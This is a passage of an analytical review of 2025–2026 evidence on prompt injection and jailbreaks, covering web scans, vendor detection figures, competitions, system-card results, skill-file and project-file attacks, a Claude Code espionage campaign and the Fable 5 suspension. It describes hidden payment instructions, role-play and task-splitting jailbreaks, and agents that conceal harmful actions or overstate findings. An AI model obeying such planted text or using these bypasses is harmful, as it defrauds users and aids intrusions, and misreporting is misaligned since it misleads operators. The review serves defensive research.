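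The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a pace that would triple it in a year. But Google gives no counts, so the increase is hard to interpret. Chance could easily explain a rise from 50 cases to 66 but not one from 5,000 to 6,600, though even the larger rise could come from one operator adding a line to a large site.

Google judged that the attackers showed limited sophistication. Most seemed to be individual site owners running experiments or playing jokes, and few used the theft techniques researchers published in 2025. Google still expects more and better attacks, because agents can now do more for an attacker and attackers can automate their work.

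### How the definition changes the count

A later scan shows that the number of attacks found depends on what counts as one. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, a study for the security company Signals Corps, Andrews (2026) searched the headers of 217 million web responses and found 7,959 sites with headers aimed at AI agents but only 30 injection attempts. According to Human Coders News' *Prompt injection via les en-têtes HTTP* (2026), most of the headers directed agents to a file or server meant for them.

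Khodayari and colleagues counted 5,408 header instructions from site operators in their Common Crawl sample. At the same rate, Andrews would have found nearly 1,000. Andrews may have used a stricter definition, or counted each site once while the earlier study counted every page. The two scans also covered different collections of pages.

Headers carried about 45% of the planted instructions in the Common Crawl sample. Many of these may never reach a model, because that depends on the tool that fetches the page. A planted instruction on the web is at most an attempted attack, and some don't amount to an attempt.

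Signals Corps then scanned llms.txt files, in which website owners describe their sites to language models. It found two injection attempts among 113,457 sites.

### Check Point's fivefold rise

Security companies that screen their customers' prompts can see more of what reaches an application, which a web archive can't show. In July 2026, Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* reported that detections of long malicious texts rose about fivefold between March and May, when they approached 1% of observed prompts. Detections of short malicious texts stayed roughly level.

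Check Point Research considers this a sign that indirect prompt injection is becoming a practical threat, because attacks that arrive in documents and web pages tend to be longer. That is a reasonable guess, but we can't tell who wrote a text from its length. Some role-play jailbreaks of 2023, which users typed or pasted themselves, were also long, and a planted instruction can be a single line.

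The report's section on prompt injection doesn't give the number of prompts or customers, or the length at which a text counts as long. It includes a chart of the "median" detection rate but doesn't specify what the median is taken over. If it is the middle value among customers, a few ordinary customers seeing more attacks could raise it sharply, even if the total hardly changed.

Detections may also have risen because prompts became longer. Suppose that 1,000 of every 10,000 prompts were long in March and 5,000 were long in May, and that 2% of the long ones were malicious in both months. Detections would rise from 20 to 100, or from 0.2% to 1% of all prompts. Check Point Research observes that prompts came to include larger blocks of outside content as companies adopted agents. In that case, applications would be meeting more attacks because they were processing more text, even if attackers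 had not changed their methods.

False alarms could also matter at rates this low. Google set one of the detectors it tested on Gemini to flag 1% of harmless text, as high as Check Point's figure for all long detections in May. Part of the rise might therefore come from a change to Check Point's detector or to the kinds of documents its customers process.

Another finding in Check Point's report suggests that people were still attacking applications directly. The most common aim of the attacks Check Point reviewed in late 2025 was to extract the system prompt, whereas Khodayari and colleagues found that aim in only nine of their 15,387 planted instructions. The difference would make sense if many of the attacks Check Point saw came from people typing into chatbots, but the report doesn't give the numbers needed to check this.

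### Payment scams and tools for sale

Some of the pages researchers found in 2026 were plainly criminal. In April the security company Forcepoint found one with complete instructions for an AI agent to make a PayPal payment, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Another steered agents towards a donation link. A third text, widely distributed, seemed to be a test of which AI systems would respond.

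Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two more campaigns in July. In one, an attacker built a page that posed as software documentation and pushed it up the search results. Text hidden from human readers told AI agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, and explained how to pay for it. The visible page tried to sell the key to human programmers too. In the other campaign, a fake version of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, contained instructions for models to treat it as the real one.

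Zscaler, a security company, built an agent with a web browser, payment tools and no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models in a test environment. Four models made the payment. Two models misjudged the fake DeBank site in at least one version of the second test, but no model did when the researchers also showed it the real site.

There is no public evidence that an agent paid outside the test. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but SC Media reports that none of the payments matched the small amount the page requested. A Zscaler director told SC Media that the attacker might have kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits.

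Zscaler described its test results as "measurable real-world impact", although no real money had moved. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, then mistakenly reported that the tests had caused unauthorised payments and financial losses.

In July, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reported that criminals on closed forums were developing and advertising tools for indirect prompt injection. In August, Cybersecurity Dive gave the price as $150 a month and said the tools hide instructions in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations. The adverts show that sellers expect demand, but not how many customers they have or whether the tools work. Proofpoint wrote that companies were likely to see some of the methods in the coming months.

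Planted text can also help someone hide from a defender's AI. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes a script that a user uploaded to the company's platform. It was padded with thousands of lines of messages to AI code reviewers, in several languages, saying that it was legitimate. An archive of public web pages would be unlikely to contain the script.

### Counting the two attacks together

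None of these sources compares the number of direct and indirect attempts. Check Point's division by length comes closest, but length is a poor indicator of where the text came from. The 2025 agent competition compared how often the two approaches succeeded, not how often real attackers choose each one.

Combining the existing counts wouldn't solve the problem, because each has its own gaps and errors.

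| Method | What it misses | What can inflate the count |
|---|---|---|
| Searching web archives | Email, private files, sites that require a login, and pages that show the text only to AI agents | Jokes, copyright notices, and one operator's line repeated on thousands of pages |
| Screening customers' prompts | Attacks the detector doesn't recognise, and applications that don't use it | False alarms, and one person's repeated attempts |
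| Watching criminal forums | Attackers who build their own tools | Adverts for tools that don't work or that nobody buys |
| Collecting incident reports | Victims who never noticed, and companies that kept quiet | Tests that later accounts describe as thefts |
| Collecting shared jailbreak prompts | Prompts that people keep private | Copies, and prompts that no longer work |

Even if researchers could detect every attack, they would have to decide what counts as one attempt. Suppose 10,000 assistants read one planted web page, while one user tries 100 versions of a jailbreak. Researchers searching the web would find one planted instruction and no jailbreak attempts. The companies that run the assistants would see 10,000 indirect attempts and 100 jailbreak attempts. If researchers counted attackers instead, they would find one of each type.

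Those companies could produce a much better comparison than anyone else because their software assembles the context and can record whether a suspicious passage came from the user's message or from a web page, email or tool. They could publish both counts, along with the number of messages and documents they screened and a check of how many detections were real. Both counts would still miss attacks that no detector recognises.

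## 2026: how often current models obey planted instructions

The models that Khodayari and colleagues tested followed about 4% of the planted instructions they read as plain text, but few of those instructions came from skilled attackers. By 2026, the best models resisted more than 99% of individual attempts in some tests against more determined attackers, and new models mostly did better than the ones they replaced. But the models were much weaker against an attacker who could keep trying, or who changed a detail of the user's task instead of giving the model a new task.

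### A competition that rewarded hidden attacks

Gray Swan AI, which ran the 2025 agent competition, later held one devoted to indirect prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people competed for $40,000 and made 271,588 attempts against 13 models.

The competition had 41 scenarios. The agent used tools such as email in 18 of them, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer through its screen in 8. Participants controlled one piece of content that the agent would read, and tried to make it take a harmful action close to its current task. In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker wants the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

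In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. Software checked the action, and a language model scored the reply. The organisers added the second condition because few users will search through the long record of everything an agent did.

Overall, 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3.2%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios in the final results, and against Opus 4.5 in 13.

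These rates would be higher without the secrecy condition. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply concealed the attack in about 53% of those cases. Opus 4.5 concealed the attack in only 23.7% of such cases, so it must have taken the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Progress since the 2025 competition, where about 3.4% of attempts succeeded, is hard to measure because that competition had no secrecy condition and included direct attacks. It also used older models.

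Participants could read the whole conversation before writing the planted text, and they knew which action to aim for. A real attacker would usually lack these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks on a single turn of a conversation. That claim seems too strong, because the average includes many attempts by less experienced participants, and an expert with the same information could probably do better.

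The organisers also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One participant's set of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who doesn't know which model a product uses could therefore develop attacks on a robust one.

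### What the developers report

Developers now publish their own prompt injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The table combines figures from VentureBeat's account of the Claude Opus 4.6 card, published in February 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). An attack counts as a success if at least one of the stated number of tries worked.

| Model | Test | Safeguards | Tries | Attack success |
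|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | Off | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | Off | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | Off | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | On | 200 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's attacks in three settings | Not specified | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's attacks in three settings | On | 15 | 8.5% |

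The two companies' figures can't be compared, because the attacks, the settings and the number of tries all differ. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra both have a figure of 8.5%, but it measures different things. In the competition, 8.5% of single attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro worked, and many of the attempts made were clumsy. For GPT-6 Astra, 8.5% is the chance that at least one of 15 tries works when all the attacks come from a curated set.

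The comparison between OpenAI's two models is fairer, since both faced the same 1,810 attacks. But OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.6 Sol had safeguards switched on, as GPT-6 Astra did, so the safeguards may account for part of the improvement. The attacks came from competitions held in the first months of 2026, so none were designed against GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's internal test shows a larger gain. Resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% of queries, so failures became about 18 times rarer. On Gray Swan's attacks, the success rate fell only to about a third of its earlier level. The two tests count success differently, and another likely reason for the gap is that the internal attacks come from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models.

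In the internal tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections and failed roughly 20 times as often on indirect ones. Both failure rates are tiny, and the difference might depend on how hard each set of attacks was. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes a similar pattern for the previous model, which rarely failed on direct attacks but failed more often on attacks that came through tools or outside content.

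Anthropic's figures for coding agents show how changing a test can hide progress. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, reports from the June system card for Claude Fable 5 that adaptive attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. Both rates are higher than the 0% for Opus 4.6 in February, more likely because Anthropic had changed the scenarios or found better attacks than because its coding agents had become easier to attack.

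### Why a low rate may not be enough

A planted instruction that fails costs an attacker little, so the attacker can try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that k independent tries all fail is (1 − p)^k, so

P(at least one success in k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The table applies the formula to the lowest and highest rates in the Gray Swan competition, with 1% for comparison.

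| Success rate per try | After 10 tries | After 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 8.5% | 58.9% | More than 99.9% |

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that earlier tries don't affect later ones. Real attacks seldom meet these conditions. In the competition, participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, they should have succeeded at least once in about 80% of scenarios, but they did so in 35%. Attempts weren't spread evenly across scenarios, but the main reason for the gap is probably that some scenarios were much easier than others, so many of the successes fell in the same few.

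The screen-based tests of Opus 4.6 show the same pattern. If every attempt had a 17.8% chance of succeeding, attackers would have passed a 78.6% success rate after eight attempts, but they needed 200 to reach it. Some attacks or scenarios must have been far harder than average. The formula therefore tends to exaggerate the risk when p is an average over targets of varying difficulty, but not for a company whose product is one of the easy targets.

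Attempts are also not independent when the attacker learns from each failure, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed. In the competition, successes mostly grew in step with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. For several models, successes began to rise faster at some point between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found an approach that others could reuse.

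Repeating the same text may also help an attacker, because a model doesn't always respond in the same way. Many of the successful attacks failed at least once when the organisers reran them on the same model. But a company that notices repeated failed attempts can block the sender or update its filters, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed.

### Changing the user's own task

Most tests check whether planted text can make an agent do a new task, such as sending files to a stranger. But an attacker may only want the agent to do the user's task slightly wrong. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) calls this "task tampering".

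In one example, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, where the authorised amount is $899.99. The buyer, who can submit evidence in the dispute, writes that the correct amount is $1,074.99. The attack succeeds if the agent pays the buyer's figure, even if the buyer never gave it a command.

The Amazon researchers define the attack by authority, much as Chang and colleagues did. Planted text is an injection if it is meant to settle a decision that its author has no right to make. If the user had only asked what reason the buyer gave for wanting a refund, a false reason would be misinformation but not an injection, because the buyer is the proper source for that answer.

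They built 90 such cases, set in an office, a software project and an online marketplace. For each case they wrote several attacks that aimed at the same harmful result by different means. One might tell the agent to issue the larger refund, while others might cite an invented policy, warn of a penalty for paying less, or claim that the larger amount is the authorised one. The 1,343 attacks of this kind, plus 90 that combined several means, succeeded 17.0% of the time on average across five models. Plain commands succeeded 15.0% of the time, false statements about the current situation 18.6%, and invented rules 21.2%.

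The difference grew once the researchers added defences. The table shows six of the eight setups they tested.

| Defence | All attacks | Plain commands | False statements about the current state | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 15.0% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Delimiters around untrusted text | 15.6% | 12.7% | 18.9% | 98.7% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 6.3% | 15.8% | 98.5% |
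| Finding and removing planted text | 6.6% | 2.4% | 12.1% | 98.0% |
| Rules on which tool calls are allowed (Progent) | 15.4% | 12.4% | 18.1% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Defenses that find and remove planted text stopped most of the commands but missed many false statements, which look like the ordinary content of a dispute or an email. Rules on tool calls did little because the agent needs the refund tool and only the amount is wrong. Progent, one such system, blocked fewer than 8% of the tampered calls in a closer look at two of the models.

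CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent using it completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks, probably because those tasks depended on what the agent read while doing them. The researchers had to write CaMeL's policies and trust labels themselves, so a different set might have let the agent complete more tasks.

The test was easier than real use in one respect, because every user request named the source that should settle the decision. People rarely give such careful instructions, and without them an agent might find it harder to tell that the buyer had overstepped. The attacks always appeared in content the agent had to read, so 17.0% isn't an estimate of how often real disputes would go wrong.

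### Harmful lines in skill files

A skill file poses a different problem because the user installs it for the agent to follow. Schmotz and colleagues tested 202 combinations of a planted instruction and a user task, across 23 skills. In 76 combinations, the instruction was plainly harmful, such as one to encrypt the user's files and delete the originals. In the other 126, it was harmful only in some circumstances, such as one to back up each document to an outside server.

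For the second group, the researchers varied the system prompt, which contained a policy prohibiting the action, a policy authorising it, or no policy. On average across three models, agents followed the line 46.8% of the time with no policy and 26.1% when the policy prohibited the action. When the policy authorised it, following the line was the right thing to do, but agents did so 43.1% of the time, slightly less often than with no policy.

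The next table covers the plainly harmful lines. Its second column shows how many worked at least once in five runs, in which the researchers varied the skill, the user's task and the line's position.

| Model | One run | At least one of five varied runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 72.2% |
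| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 77.8% |

The columns use different sets of lines, so only large differences between them mean much. Still, extra runs helped attackers far more against GPT-5.2-Codex than against Opus 4.5. If five tries at 15.9% each had been independent, the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 would have been 57.9%, but it was 16.7%. The model seems to have refused most of these lines however the researchers presented them, and to have obeyed a few quite consistently.

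Schmotz and colleagues didn't optimise their attacks, yet these rates are far above those in the competition, where Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 obeyed planted instructions in 1% of attempts or fewer. Training a model to distrust text in emails and web pages evidently doesn't protect it much when the text arrives in a file of instructions.

Attacks succeeded more often when the harmful part was in a separate script. For lines that depend on circumstances, the success rate was 71.8% with a script and 53.8% with text alone. In many cases, the agent ran the script without reading it. Language models that screened skills before installation caught most planted lines and approved at least 88% of clean skills, but most of them still rejected skills whose instructions the policy had expressly authorised.

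### Are stronger models still easier to redirect?

In tests from 2023 and 2024, more capable models were often more vulnerable. The correlation between capability and attack success was 0.64 in BIPIA and about 0.73 in AgentDojo. The 2026 competition did not repeat this pattern. Across 13 models, the correlation was −0.31, with capability measured by scores on a set of difficult science questions. With so few models, a correlation that weak could easily be chance (p = 0.3), so it doesn't show that capability protects a model.

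Who trained the model seems to matter more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both score around 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Attacks generally succeeded less often on the Claude and GPT models than on either of these.

The clearest evidence of a reversal comes from comparing successive models from the same developer. Each row of the table compares two models on the same test.

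| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Task tampering, no defence | Claude Sonnet 4: 20.6% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 11.1% |
| Rerun of the competition's successful attacks | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 45% | Gemini 3 Pro: 16% |
| Adaptive attacks on coding agents | Claude Opus 4.8: 2.09% | Claude Fable 5: 0.41% |
| Gray Swan's attacks, 15 tries | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |

The Gemini row makes the improvement look slightly larger than it is. The organisers chose some of the attacks for having worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Gemini 3 Pro wasn't in the competition. But those attacks were at most about a seventh of the set, so they can't explain most of the gap.

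The task-tampering row is especially informative about obedience rather than skill, because paying the wrong refund takes no more skill than paying the right one. Sonnet 4.5's lower rate in that row is therefore hard to explain except by a weaker tendency to treat the planted text's claims as true.

Evidence conflicts on whether larger models of the same generation resist planted instructions better. In the competition, the larger Claude 4.5 models did better: attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus, 1.0% against Sonnet and 1.3% against Haiku, the smallest. On plainly harmful lines in skill files, Haiku did better than Opus in single runs, and both did far better than Sonnet. The gap between Haiku and Opus came from only six of 82 lines and reversed with five varied runs. Sonnet's result is too far from the others to dismiss, and it doesn't fit a simple rule that resistance rises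 or falls with model size.

The most likely explanation for the recent gains is that developers began training against planted instructions on a large scale. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's robustness to more training against GPT-Red. More reasoning may also help. In the rerun, attacks succeeded on Kimi K2 30% of the time when it reasoned before acting and 35% when it didn't, but this is a small difference in a single model.

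Progress has been uneven. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted injection better than Sonnet 4.6. Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, had the best result at the time on Gray Swan's benchmark, but Anthropic judged it broadly comparable to two earlier models across all of its tests of attacks on agents.

A model can also become better at resisting planted instructions while refusing fewer malicious requests from its own users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test. But in tests of coding and computer use without the production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused users' malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated.

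## 2025 to 2026: jailbreaks as a route to misusing the strongest models

The tools that let a planted instruction do damage are just as useful to a malicious user. In March 2024 Willison knew of no real crime that had depended on a jailbreak. By late 2025 working jailbreaks were harder to find, but each could do much more harm, because someone who got past a coding agent's safety training could use the agent to break into other people's computers.

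### No more easy prompts

In 2023 anyone could copy a working jailbreak from Reddit, and some of the most effective stayed online for months. By early 2026 criminals were finding working jailbreaks much harder to get, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026). In some forum discussions, users told people asking for a Claude jailbreak that the easy public prompts were gone, that Reddit had banned jailbreaking communities, and that developing a new jailbreak was expensive because the accounts involved would not last.

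Finding a new jailbreak usually takes many attempts, and the company can close a user's account over a failed one.

The discussions show what some forum users believed about one company's models, but they don't show how many people were trying. Forums attract mostly unskilled attackers, and Check Point Research notes that capable ones leave far fewer traces there. Check Point first thought a team had built VoidLink, an advanced set of tools for attacking Linux computers. Files the developer left exposed then revealed that one person had built it in under a week with a commercial AI coding tool.

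### Jailbreaks in project files

On the same forums, Check Point Research found a packaged jailbreak for Claude Code that was delivered through a configuration file instead of a typed prompt. Claude Code reads this file from the folder it works in, and programmers normally use it to describe the project and how they want the agent to behave. The package used the file to give the agent a new role and tell it to drop its safety rules. Screenshots on the forum purportedly showed that the agent had then written a program for secretly controlling someone else's computer. Because the screenshots came with the package, they are weak evidence that the method worked reliably.

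Check Point Research calls this a qualitative shift from manipulating a model's replies to abusing the way an agent works. The trick itself is older, since DAN also gave the model a new role and new rules. But a coding agent has good reason to follow its project file, much as it has to follow a skill file.

A jailbreak placed in a project file resembles an indirect prompt injection because the instructions arrive in a file. It is still a jailbreak under the definitions used here, because the attacker is the user, who put the file there on purpose and wants the result. If a stranger hid the same file in a project that a programmer downloaded, it would be an indirect prompt injection, so scanning the file alone can't distinguish the two attacks.

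Someone who installs a packaged jailbreak from a criminal forum could be both attacker and victim, because they are giving a stranger's instructions to an agent that can run commands on their own computer.

### An espionage campaign that used Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of successful intrusions. MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hacking groups and their methods, describes the group only as probably linked to China.

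The hackers got past Claude's safety training mainly through role-play. They claimed to work for legitimate security companies and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, which hid the attack's wider purpose.

This story was much more believable than DAN's. Security testers really do probe networks and try stolen passwords, and their work is legitimate because the network's owner has permitted it. A filter can't determine from a request to scan a server whether the owner has given permission. Planted instructions pose the same problem.

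Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. At its busiest, the campaign sent several requests per second.

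Claude often overstated its findings, sometimes claiming to have passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source software, and Claude's main contribution was to do a lot of work quickly.

The hackers' sustained activity eventually exposed them. Anthropic investigated for ten days, closed accounts as it identified them, and notified the organisations affected. Its estimate of Claude's share of the work rests on activity records that outsiders can't examine. Even if that estimate is well off, a jailbreak still helped hackers get into real organisations.

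### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with classifiers meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work. A hacker soon claimed to have jailbroken the model with a prompt. Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

Amazon researchers reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that it should have refused to look for. On 12 June, after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke by phone with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the US government told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw its models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

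The US government then imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. This was apparently the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline, according to Stan's *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

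According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that officials had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the government had acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic fixed the problem. He also accused the company of inconsistency, NewKerala (2026) reports, arguing that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation and so could hardly call a jailbreak of it minor.

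Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed how serious the jailbreak was. It said the demonstration had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected that someone eventually would, but argued that a general rule of withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases by the leading developers.

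The two sides also disagreed about how much warning Anthropic had received. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that the government had not previously indicated that it considered Fable 5 a national security threat.

Katie Moussouris, an outside security expert, described a simple jailbreak of Fable 5 in Fortune (2026). By her account, the model refused to review flawed code for security problems but repaired it when asked to fix it. The researchers then turned the repairs into scripts by hand. This is hard to filter because repairing a flaw requires finding it first, and the repair shows an attacker where the flaw was.

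Later tests mostly supported Anthropic's view of the severity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three other models, including the openly available Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. It also discloses that Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit one of them, which the first statement had left out. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same code, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

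The dispute was partly about what to measure. Sacks focused on what the model could do if its safeguards failed, while Anthropic focused on what this jailbreak had given an attacker. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the examples in the report offered nothing beyond what other models did, but they can't rule out that somebody could have extended the method to more dangerous tasks.

Fable 5's design made such a dispute likely. Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. A user can therefore get past a classifier but get answers only to requests within that margin. Both sides could accurately call that a bypass and still disagree about whether it mattered.

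Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's terms, under which Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models.

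By comparison, no government ordered Copilot offline over EchoLeak, although the flaw put companies' private files at risk. The reaction to a security flaw evidently depends both on what it exposes and on what officials fear the model could do.

To make such decisions more consistent, Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, began drafting a way to score jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
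- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people can find it

Amazon's jailbreak would presumably score low on the first two. It would score higher on the last, because a plainly worded request was enough and news reports soon described it.

### Comparing the cost of a jailbreak

Two weeks after Fable 5 returned, the research organisation FAR.AI tested it alongside three competitors. The test, described in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), used five steps to measure how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

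1. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as role-play framings and text encodings, mostly from public sources. These can form more than 100 million combinations.
2. Software chose 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500.
3. They tried each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Combinations that worked on at least half the requests in an area went on to 24 new ones, and those that passed again faced the full set of 72.
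4. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in any one area.
5. They divided the cost of the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found.

| Model | Found by random search | Found with expert choices | Average cost per jailbreak | Stricter estimate, by area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206, except biology |
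| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581, except biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

The average spreads the cost of a whole search over every jailbreak found, so it is not quite the cost of finding one. At $58 each, the 63 jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 imply a search that cost about $3,700 in total. The stricter estimate assumes an attacker who tests combinations one at a time, drops weak ones early, confirms promising ones on about 100 requests and stops at the first success. It also accounts for many of the jailbreaks being close variants of each other. Even by this estimate, jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro costs only slightly more than $300.

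Expertise helped a lot. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%.

The figure for the two strongest models is a lower bound. If more than about three in 1,000 random combinations worked, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would be below 5%. We can therefore be 95% confident that an attacker would need to test more than 300 combinations on average to find one that works. The bound applies only to attackers who try combinations at random.

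Biology was an exception even for the weaker models. The cost estimates for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro include no universal biology jailbreak, so *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* overstates the result in describing a $58 attack on Grok as working in every area. Experts had found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3, but Grok 4.5 was no better protected than Grok 4.3 in the other four areas.

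The test also left out attacks that change in response to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, but experts at the UK AI Security Institute developed one for the model's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours. The two teams may have tested different versions of those safeguards, but the results suggest that a determined expert could do better than FAR.AI's toolkit.

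Cisco, which sells network and security products, tested 15 closed models and found a similar weakness. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.2% of the time with a single message and 11.2% over several turns. For GPT-5.4 the rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7%.

The ranking is easier to trust than the prices because changing the assumptions behind the cost estimate altered the dollar figures but not the order of the models. F5 (2026), another security vendor, also placed Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last among the models it tested. But FAR.AI tested only chats, so its results don't show how well any of these models would resist hackers who gave an agent a series of innocent-looking tasks.

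### Models that need no jailbreak

Jailbreaking a well-protected model makes sense only if it can do something useful to the attacker that a less protected model can't. Many attackers could instead download an open-weight model and run it themselves, without a provider that could close their account.

Open models aren't always easy to jailbreak with a prompt. *aiXamine* (2026) gave two open Qwen3.5 models scores above 99 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks, slightly higher than Claude 4.5 and well above Gemini 3, which scored 70. But prompt tests don't measure how a model behaves after someone removes its refusal training. FAR.AI's own work shows how useful a less restricted model can be. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken version of the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of their harmful test requests and sample answers, and had open models rate the requests because closed ones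 often refused.

At the start of 2026, many criminals still found privately run models disappointing. In forum discussions observed by Check Point Research, users put the cost of a good private system at $5,000 to $50,000 and complained that the models made things up. One seller of hacking tools called running a model locally "more of a burden than something productive" and still found commercial models useful despite their restrictions.

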